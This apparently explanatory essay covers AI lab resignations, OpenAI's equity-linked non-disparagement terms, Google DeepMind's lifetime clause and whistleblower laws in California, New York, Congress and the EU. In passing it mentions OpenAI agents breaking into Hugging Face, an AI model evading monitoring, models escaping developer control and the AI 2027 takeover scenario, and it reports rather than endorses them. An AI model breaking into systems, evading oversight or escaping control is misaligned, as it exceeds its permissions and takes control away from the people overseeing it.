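A lab usually promises a new researcher a block of shares and transfers ownership gradually, which is called vesting. Suppose the block is worth $4 million and vests evenly over four years. A researcher who resigns after two and a half years keeps $2.5 million of vested equity and loses the other $1.5 million. Each extra month of work is worth about $83,000, and more if the share price rises. Jacob Coxon left unvested shares behind when he resigned from Anthropic.

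Even vested shares can be hard to sell. Staff at Google and Meta can sell theirs on the stock market, but an employee of a private company usually has to wait for a tender offer, a sale in which the company lets investors buy shares from its staff. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this control gives labs enormous leverage to make people sign broad secrecy agreements. Koch runs a non-profit that advises employees of AI companies on whistleblowing.

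Two kinds of contract limit what researchers can say after they leave. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing the company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Someone bound only by confidentiality can say that the lab is moving too fast, but cannot publish the internal test results that prompted the worry. A non-disparagement agreement would also forbid them from criticising the lab's speed.

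Labs have good reasons to require confidentiality, since a rival or a foreign government could use their methods. Non-disparagement agreements are harder to defend, but employers often offer extra severance pay in exchange for signing, and a departing employee can turn it down. OpenAI instead asked departing staff to sign such an agreement to keep what they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit papers

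Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release in which they gave up legal claims against the company and promised never to criticise it. Vox (2024) revealed that anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed, so those who kept quiet could not explain why.

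Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from speaking openly about what he was giving up. Sayidali and colleagues say he put nearly $2 million in equity at risk. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that the equity was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Vox published its report on 17 May, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI resigned. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, and said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision.

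A second Vox report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, made that harder to believe. Vox had obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over its employees' equity. In two cases Vox examined, the company gave departing employees seven days to sign a long and complicated set of papers. Altman was responsible for the documents he signed, though he may not have read everything in them.

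On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the promise not to criticise the company. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company confirmed that it was releasing most former employees from that promise. The exceptions were people whose agreements also bound OpenAI not to criticise them. Some LessWrong readers worried that outsiders could not check how many people OpenAI had released, because anyone still bound might be unable to say so.

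The provision could have deterred people from speaking even if OpenAI had never taken back equity, as Altman stated, because the company would have no need to carry out a threat that everyone obeyed. Someone with $2 million of vested equity who sees a 5 per cent chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $100,000 for speaking, plus any legal fees. Most people would also worry about the small chance of losing nearly everything they own.

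Kokotajlo kept his equity, and his refusal helped free most of OpenAI's former staff from their promises. It hardly mattered that OpenAI could hire another governance researcher, because it needed every departing employee to sign to keep the agreement secret. The success was narrow, since it changed what people could say about OpenAI without slowing the company down. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, while the law offered Kokotajlo very little protection.

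In a separate dispute, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They alleged that the contracts required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI says it has since corrected the contracts.

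### Google's lifetime clause

Non-disparagement agreements persisted elsewhere after the publicity about OpenAI. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that many employees at Google DeepMind in London had signed a sweeping non-disparagement agreement as a condition of employment. Dozens of them had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to *1984*. One told the Post that even if Google could not enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

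Applicants asked to sign a non-disparagement clause when they join a lab have no vested shares at stake, and those with other offers can refuse. But applicants do not know what they might later want to criticise. They may also think they lose nothing by making a lifelong promise, because they expect to admire their new employer.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, openly broke the clause. She had objected to Google's cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, failed to persuade managers to act, and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had been ready for Google to fire her but thought that "being sued by Google is different". In the first week of November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it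 after leaving. Google also said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

Liguori was protesting about military use, not extinction risk, but the same clause covered both. As at OpenAI, the company backed down within days of unfavourable press coverage. Its assurance to UK staff is weaker than removing the clause from their contracts, because later managers could withdraw it.

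### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024). They argued that labs know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have little obligation to share that information. They added that employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account until governments oversee them effectively.

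Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI, and four of those were still there. All four signed anonymously. The only current employee of any lab to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. *No gagging*: a company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity.
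2. *An anonymous channel*: it will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. *Open criticism*: it will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. *A last resort*: it will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

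The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. Hilton and colleagues accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel where one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public where none does. A company could reasonably object that an employee might misjudge both the danger and the harm of publishing, and that nobody can take back a published secret. But a company has less reason to answer its critics if it can keep their evidence secret for ever.

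The signatories could not simply rely on existing whistleblower law, because most of it protects people who report lawbreaking. Congress passed much of it after financial scandals, including the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. A researcher who thinks a lab is about to train a model it cannot control usually can't point to a broken law, as an accountant who reports false accounts can, because training such a model may be legal.

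Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. It is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned a government body. A federal law covers warnings of "substantial and specific" danger, but only if they come from government employees.

### What the law protects in December 2026

California went furthest towards filling this gap for AI companies with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to stop those employees from reporting one. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

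SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a cyberattack ordered by a human would not count, however large.

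Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can use this protection. LawAI thinks a court could interpret this group to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The limit may produce better-informed reports, but employees who are unsure whether they qualify may decide not to report. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis, although labs often hire outsiders to test their models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments had weakened the safeguards.

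California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the safety teams who report illegal conduct to the government. That includes breaches of SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about those risks. A researcher whose company skips a test it publicly promised therefore has much firmer protection than one who thinks the promised tests are inadequate.

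Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with their directors every quarter. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. A successful lawsuit could cost it far more.

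New York's general whistleblower law is broader. Since January 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They do not have to point to a law that was broken, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person is enough. They must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

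Congress has considered a similar nationwide rule for AI workers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager. Workers who faced retaliation could get their jobs back, along with double their lost pay and other damages, and no contract could remove these rights.

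Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far but find gaps in it. It does not clearly forbid companies from taking back equity, the threat Kokotajlo faced. It would also make secrecy agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers without punishing companies for imposing them. The SEC, by contrast, treats a contract that bars people from reporting to it as an offence even if it silences nobody. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, add that the bill might not cover evaluators hired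 to test frontier models or employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

In the European Union, the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections cover former workers, contractors, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's report. They apply only to reports about breaches of the law, but the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Neglecting some dangers is therefore illegal in the EU, though it is lawful in most of America.

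| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Does it protect going public? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law and substantial, specific dangers | No | In force in this form since January 2022 |
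| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law, security flaws and substantial, specific dangers | No | Proposed in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Workers and contractors, current or former | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes, in limited circumstances | In force since August 2026 |

Legal protection also depends on where a researcher works. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but European law may do little to stop an American employer from retaliating. DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU and rely on British law, which protects some warnings of danger to health or safety, even if a contract forbids them.

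### A researcher who thinks the race is reckless

None of these laws clearly protects someone who simply believes that the labs are racing towards disaster, because the laws concern a particular danger or a particular company's breach of a rule rather than the conduct of a whole industry. A court might reasonably ask which model is dangerous, what it could do and what the company has failed to do about it.

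Some researchers could turn a general worry into a protected report by making it specific. "We are moving too fast" would probably not be protected anywhere. "This model evaded our monitoring, and managers plan to give it more access next week" could be protected in New York, and also in California if the law covered the employee and the possible harm was large enough. "We published a safety plan and are ignoring it" would be the easiest report to defend in California.

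The American laws also do little for people like Hinton, who want to persuade the public, because they protect reports to officials and managers, not interviews or open letters. Even in Europe, the law usually protects people who go public only if they have reported to the authorities and seen no proper response, or have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. A researcher who has left and reveals no secrets may not need a whistleblower law, provided no contract forbids criticism. For that person, the first principle of the Right to Warn letter, which asks companies not to forbid criticism about risks, matters more than most of the laws passed since.

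### What happens to people who report

Evidence from other industries supports the fear of retaliation. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of the cases, more than auditors or the SEC did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

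The share of all employees who suffer for raising a concern may not be 82 per cent, because the study leaves out complaints that a company dealt with quietly, and the named whistleblowers were few and had accused their employers of serious fraud. AI researchers have an advantage over many of these whistleblowers, since labs compete fiercely for staff and a good researcher can find other work. But every lab might hesitate to hire someone who has publicly criticised the industry.

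Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. A similar reward would be hard to design for AI, because a warning that prevents a disaster doesn't recover any money to share.

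Retaliation is hard to prove in individual cases. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the firing may make other employees more cautious either way.

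Uncertainty about the rules also discourages people from speaking. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that sweeping secrecy agreements deter employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading lab to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

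### What a leaver still may not reveal

Researchers who are free to criticise a lab after leaving usually still have to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo refused the exit agreement but said he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI. Former employees generally cannot reveal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unpublished training methods, customers' data or product plans. Private test results and internal messages are usually confidential too, and they may be the best evidence that a lab is taking too much risk.

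A former employee whose contract forbids sharing details can say that a lab is being reckless but may be unable to show why. Readers have to rely on the speaker's reputation and on what the company has already made public. The company can dismiss the warning as vague, even if the contract is the only reason it lacks detail.

Officials can see more than the public. A 2016 federal law lets people who are reporting a suspected breach of the law disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer. California's SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law because the reports could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports with names removed.

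## What did the resignations of 2024 to early 2026 change?

A resignation has an effect only if it leads to something that would not otherwise have happened. That could be a change in the company's conduct, a new law, a shift in public opinion, or another person's decision to leave, stay or turn down a job.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a resignation changed anything. On 22 January 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven technology companies about advertising in chatbots (Office of Senator Markey, *Urges transparency from OpenAI on its announcement*, 2026). Eighteen days later, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the advertisements the company was starting to show in ChatGPT. If she had resigned first, Markey's letter would have looked like a result of her resignation, even though both were reacting to an announcement OpenAI had made on 16 January.

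The resignations' effect on public opinion is even harder to trace. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that three polling and research groups found that Americans turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, just as Hitzig and a researcher at Anthropic were resigning in public. But neither resignation was about data centres, and in a later survey 77 per cent of respondents worried about higher electricity prices.

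There is better evidence that a resignation changed something when an official cites it, a colleague gives it as a reason for leaving, or a company reverses a decision that the resignation exposed. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit contract meets this standard, because the company dropped the terms within a week of the first press report. Most of the other departures are harder to judge.

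### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

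Sutskever and Leike both resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Sutskever did not criticise the company. He had voted to dismiss Sam Altman the previous November, then said he regretted it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that he never came back to work after Altman's return. But Leike complained on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that his disagreements with OpenAI's leaders had reached a breaking point.

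OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was closing the team and reassigning them. Six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, while one said it had existed from the start.

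The resignations therefore didn't cause the shortage of computing power, which probably contributed to Leike's decision to leave. The departures may have hastened the end of the team. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough standing to get it computing power, but he had already been absent for six months. By leaving, Leike gave up running a team that lacked the means to do its work and became free to describe its position in public.

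*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker article in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest and worst chips. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

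The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, and one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 20 per cent a year for four years or 5 per cent a year. If it meant 5 per cent, and the company's computing power had since doubled, the team was due only 2.5 per cent of the new total in a given year. The promise was so vague that OpenAI could have fallen well short of it without anyone outside the company being able to prove it. Still, Murati's reported answer does not sound as if she thought the company was keeping its word.

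Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, OpenAI feared losing worried researchers enough to promise them resources, but not enough to keep the promise.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes. They described an approach based more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to control future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought that moving the Superalignment researchers into the main research division might have merit, but that critics had good reason for doubt. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may influence it more than one on a separate team, provided managers give the safety work time and chips.

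### What Congress did with the complaints

Leike's complaint soon reached Washington. On 22 July 2024, five senators sent Altman a dozen questions in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). They first asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20 per cent promise, and in their footnotes they cited Kahn's article and a Vox report on the two resignations. The senators had other reasons to write, including reports of a hack and of rushed testing. But they would probably not have begun with a research team's computing budget if its leader had not just resigned and complained about it.

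OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise over several years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The company said the 20 per cent would go to safety-related research, since the team that was supposed to receive it no longer existed. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep the promise, so the company did not have to give one.

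On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman. They quoted Leike's line about shiny products and asked who at OpenAI could veto a release and whether Congress needed to protect whistleblowers (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to raise concerns publicly only after a product had come out. Leike resigned the same week OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, too late for his warning to affect the release.

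The clearest link between the departures and a bill is Senator Chuck Grassley. In a letter to OpenAI that August, he cited the Right to Warn letter, which Kokotajlo and other former OpenAI employees had signed. The following May he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would make it safer for people to give warnings but would not require any lab to act on them.

William Saunders, another of the signatories, resigned in February 2024 after three years on OpenAI's technical staff, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. On 17 September he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the other witnesses, who included Margaret Mitchell, the researcher Google had fired in 2021.

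Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He thought that AGI might be only three years away and that nobody knew how to make it safe. He also told the senators something only an insider could have known, that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

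Saunders wanted legislation because, he said, companies across the industry had incentives to put speed first. He asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, testing by outsiders before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight body. He acknowledged that two of the senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had already proposed a similar framework. His testimony added an insider's support to ideas that were already before Congress.

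Former employees also supported legislation in California. In August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a safety bill called SB 1047, that OpenAI's objections to it did "not seem in good faith" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The governor vetoed the bill the following month. Saunders and Kokotajlo's support may have helped Wiener to keep going. His next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025, but it is weaker and does not require the outside testing that Saunders had asked for.

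### Three people who went on working from outside

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 without a quarrel. He had worked there for more than six years and was one of the three researchers who argued in 2019 that labs should cooperate on safety. His last job was to advise OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to publish more freely, be less biased and work on problems that affect the whole industry. He also thought he had already told the company most of what it needed to hear.

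He said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He still recommended working there, especially on safety and security, and said that everyone in the company helped shape its culture. This makes him more persuasive about the labs' readiness than someone with a grievance would be, but it also gave reporters and legislators less to pursue.

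OpenAI distributed Brundage's AGI Readiness team among other groups. Obsolete's *End of an Era* describes him as one of the last of the company's old guard in safety and governance. Some of his projects went to a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had also disbanded by February 2026. A policy researcher who had spent almost three and a half years at the company left soon after Brundage and told colleagues that his departure and the closing of the AGI Readiness team were part of the reason. Brundage's exit did contribute to another, but its effect can't be separated from that of the team's closing.

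Steven Adler led safety work on product launches and longer-term AI systems during his four years at OpenAI. He left in late 2024 and announced his departure on 27 January 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him as saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and sometimes wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to retire. He thought the race between labs had left even responsible ones stuck in "a really bad equilibrium", and hoped labs would be candid about the regulation needed to end it.

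On the same day, Altman was responding to a strong and apparently much cheaper model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases, naming DeepSeek's model as the reason. His response illustrates Adler's point and shows how little Adler's departure mattered compared with a competitor.

Kokotajlo's later work reached people in power. He founded a small research group, the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a leading American lab automates its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one ending the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the lab slows down in time to regain control. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.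 When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Leaving OpenAI allowed Kokotajlo to publish a scenario he could hardly have published while he worked there. He told Goldman that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. His former job also gave readers a reason to take the scenario seriously. It brought the danger to Vice President Vance's attention but did not persuade him that the United States could safely stop. He gave the same answer Hinton had given two years earlier.

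### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 February 2026. He had joined in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, where he worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on why chatbots flatter their users, according to Futurism. He wrote to his colleagues that "the world is in peril" and added that AI was not the only cause. Elliott, a reporter for LBC, writes that Sharma planned to take a degree in poetry and devote himself to "courageous speech".

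Sharma said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people at the company to let their values govern their actions, but he gave no example. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards. Readers could learn from the letter that a respected researcher was troubled, but not what Anthropic had done wrong or should do differently.

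Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the same day, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports, and explained why in the *New York Times* two days later. She had spent two years working on how the company built and priced its models and on its early safety policies. Her essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, is about advertising and does not mention extinction. She accepted that advertising could pay for an expensive service. But people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worried that advertisers might use this record to manipulate them.

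OpenAI had promised to label the ads clearly and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these rules, but thought the company was creating strong incentives to break them later, as Facebook had broken its early privacy promises. She proposed three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace skilled labour could pay a surcharge to subsidise everyone else, an independent board could have binding power over the use of personal data, or a trust could control the data on users' behalf.

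Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasts the researcher's specific warning with Sharma's vague one, but expresses doubt that anyone was listening. Her argument resembles Leike's, though their subjects differ, because in both cases OpenAI made a voluntary promise that was cheaper to break than to keep.

### Different reasons for leaving

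| Who | Role | Left | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | OpenAI, technical staff | February 2024 | Lost faith in its decisions about AGI | Testified to the Senate |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost trust in its leaders' handling of AGI | OpenAI changed its exit contracts; *AI 2027* |
| Sutskever | OpenAI, chief scientist | May 2024 | No public criticism | OpenAI closed Superalignment |
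| Leike | OpenAI, co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | Too little priority and computing power for safety | Members of Congress took up his complaint |
| Brundage | OpenAI, senior adviser | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | OpenAI split up his team |
| Adler | OpenAI, safety lead | Late 2024 | Alarm at the race | Press coverage |
| Sharma | Anthropic, head of a research team | February 2026 | Pressure on values, without details | Press coverage |
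| Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Press coverage and a set of proposals |

Only some of these people left because they feared a catastrophe. Leike complained about resources, and Hitzig objected to a business model. Another dispute that became public that February was over product policy. OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January for reasons she disputes. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT.

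News coverage tended to treat these departures as a single revolt. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) listed Sharma and Hitzig together with two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who had left within 24 hours of each other. It described them all as a sign of tension between worried researchers and executives eager for revenue.

The evidence doesn't show that xAI's founders left in protest. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, found that six of the twelve had gone by 11 February, and that the reasons for the latest exits were unclear. Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, thanked Musk and promised to stay close to the team. Of the founders who left earlier, one went to OpenAI, one started a venture capital firm and one had health problems. Musk, who had just merged xAI with his rocket company, said that a reorganisation to speed up growth had meant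 parting with some people. xAI's chatbot had produced sexual images of real people without their consent, but none of the founders publicly gave safety problems like this as their reason for leaving. Counting them as protesters would exaggerate how many researchers were objecting to the race.

### Who stayed

If the most cautious people leave, the labs may become more reckless. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He said those who left had not planned it together but were "individually giving up". The count is his own, and he was a critic of the company, but Goldman names eight researchers who had left besides Sutskever and Leike.

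Kokotajlo also described how such losses might become self-reinforcing. In his account, employees judge which opinions are reasonable by what the majority around them thinks, and everyone has a financial incentive to believe that the company should win the race. Each sceptic who leaves makes that belief a little more normal among those who stay. Lawfare drew the harshest conclusion from the end of Superalignment, which was that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously.

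Some safety work continued at OpenAI after the resignations. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and others at OpenAI were making its current models safer. The company also formed a new safety committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. None of this replaced a team with its own leaders and a public promise of computing power.

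Some of the cautious people OpenAI lost went to its competitors. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks and continued his alignment research there. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, also went to Anthropic, and then to Murati's start-up. Sutskever started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Moves like these preserve safety research, but they can leave one lab with most of the worried people and another with very few, which is a poor distribution if any careless lab could cause a disaster. The start-ups also add competitors to the race.

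A lab that loses its AGI safety researchers may lose help it needs now, even if AGI is decades away. Goldman notes that these researchers had produced some of the best methods of controlling today's models, for example to stop them from writing malware or giving instructions for biological weapons. Critics of the field would still see little loss in the departures from OpenAI, because they think the researchers were working on a distant problem. Goldman reports that the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the threat to humanity overhyped and AGI decades away, and thought that a preoccupation with the threat would produce laws that stifle innovation.

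The departures do not seem to have hurt OpenAI's recruitment. In June 2024, a few weeks after Leike left, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described most employees as content and jobs at the company as still highly sought after.

### A record for others to use

No one has shown that any of these resignations delayed a model or made a lab spend more on safety. Their best-documented effect was making facts public. Before May 2024, few people outside OpenAI could have known that it was refusing chips to the team it had set up to prevent a catastrophe. Two months later, senators were asking OpenAI about it in writing, and the company had to repeat its promise of computing power for safety. This gave readers some reason to believe the next researchers who spoke out.

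A warning's content mattered more than how many people saw it. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg, and Sharma's drew about a million in 48 hours. Neither figure shows how many people changed their minds. Leike had named a shortage, so reporters could ask his colleagues about it and legislators could ask Altman. Sharma's letter made no specific allegation that they could check.

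The record had little effect on OpenAI's decisions, because the company could answer a letter from Congress without changing its budget. An older episode suggests that employees have more influence before they leave. According to the New Yorker article that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's executives once discussed raising money by playing governments off against each other, so that each would be afraid not to pay. Brockman says he was not serious. The executives dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting, and one person who had objected thought Altman gave more weight to losing staff than to the risk of a war. OpenAI could keep those employees by giving up the plan, whereas Leike had already left when he published his complaint.

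## Can employees achieve together what one of them cannot?

Some OpenAI employees talked about quitting, and this ended the plan to play governments off against each other. They still had their jobs to bargain with. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why that matters in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". Managers can easily ignore a complaint, but they take it more seriously if they think the person complaining might leave.

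Suppose giving in to a demand would cost a lab $50 million and losing a researcher would cost it $1 million. A lab that cares only about money will ignore one researcher's threat to leave, but it should give in if 60 threaten to leave together. If its managers think each of the 60 has only an even chance of leaving, they expect to lose 30 people, or $30 million, and will refuse. A threat is less believable when the researcher would forfeit unvested shares by leaving, and more believable when the researcher has a job offer from a rival.

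Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch. A lab may lose its most worried researchers in the same way. But unlike a customer who switches to lorries, a researcher who leaves a lab is still affected by its models. Hirschman thought people in this position had a reason to stay and fight, or to keep fighting after they left.

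### Waiting for someone else to go first

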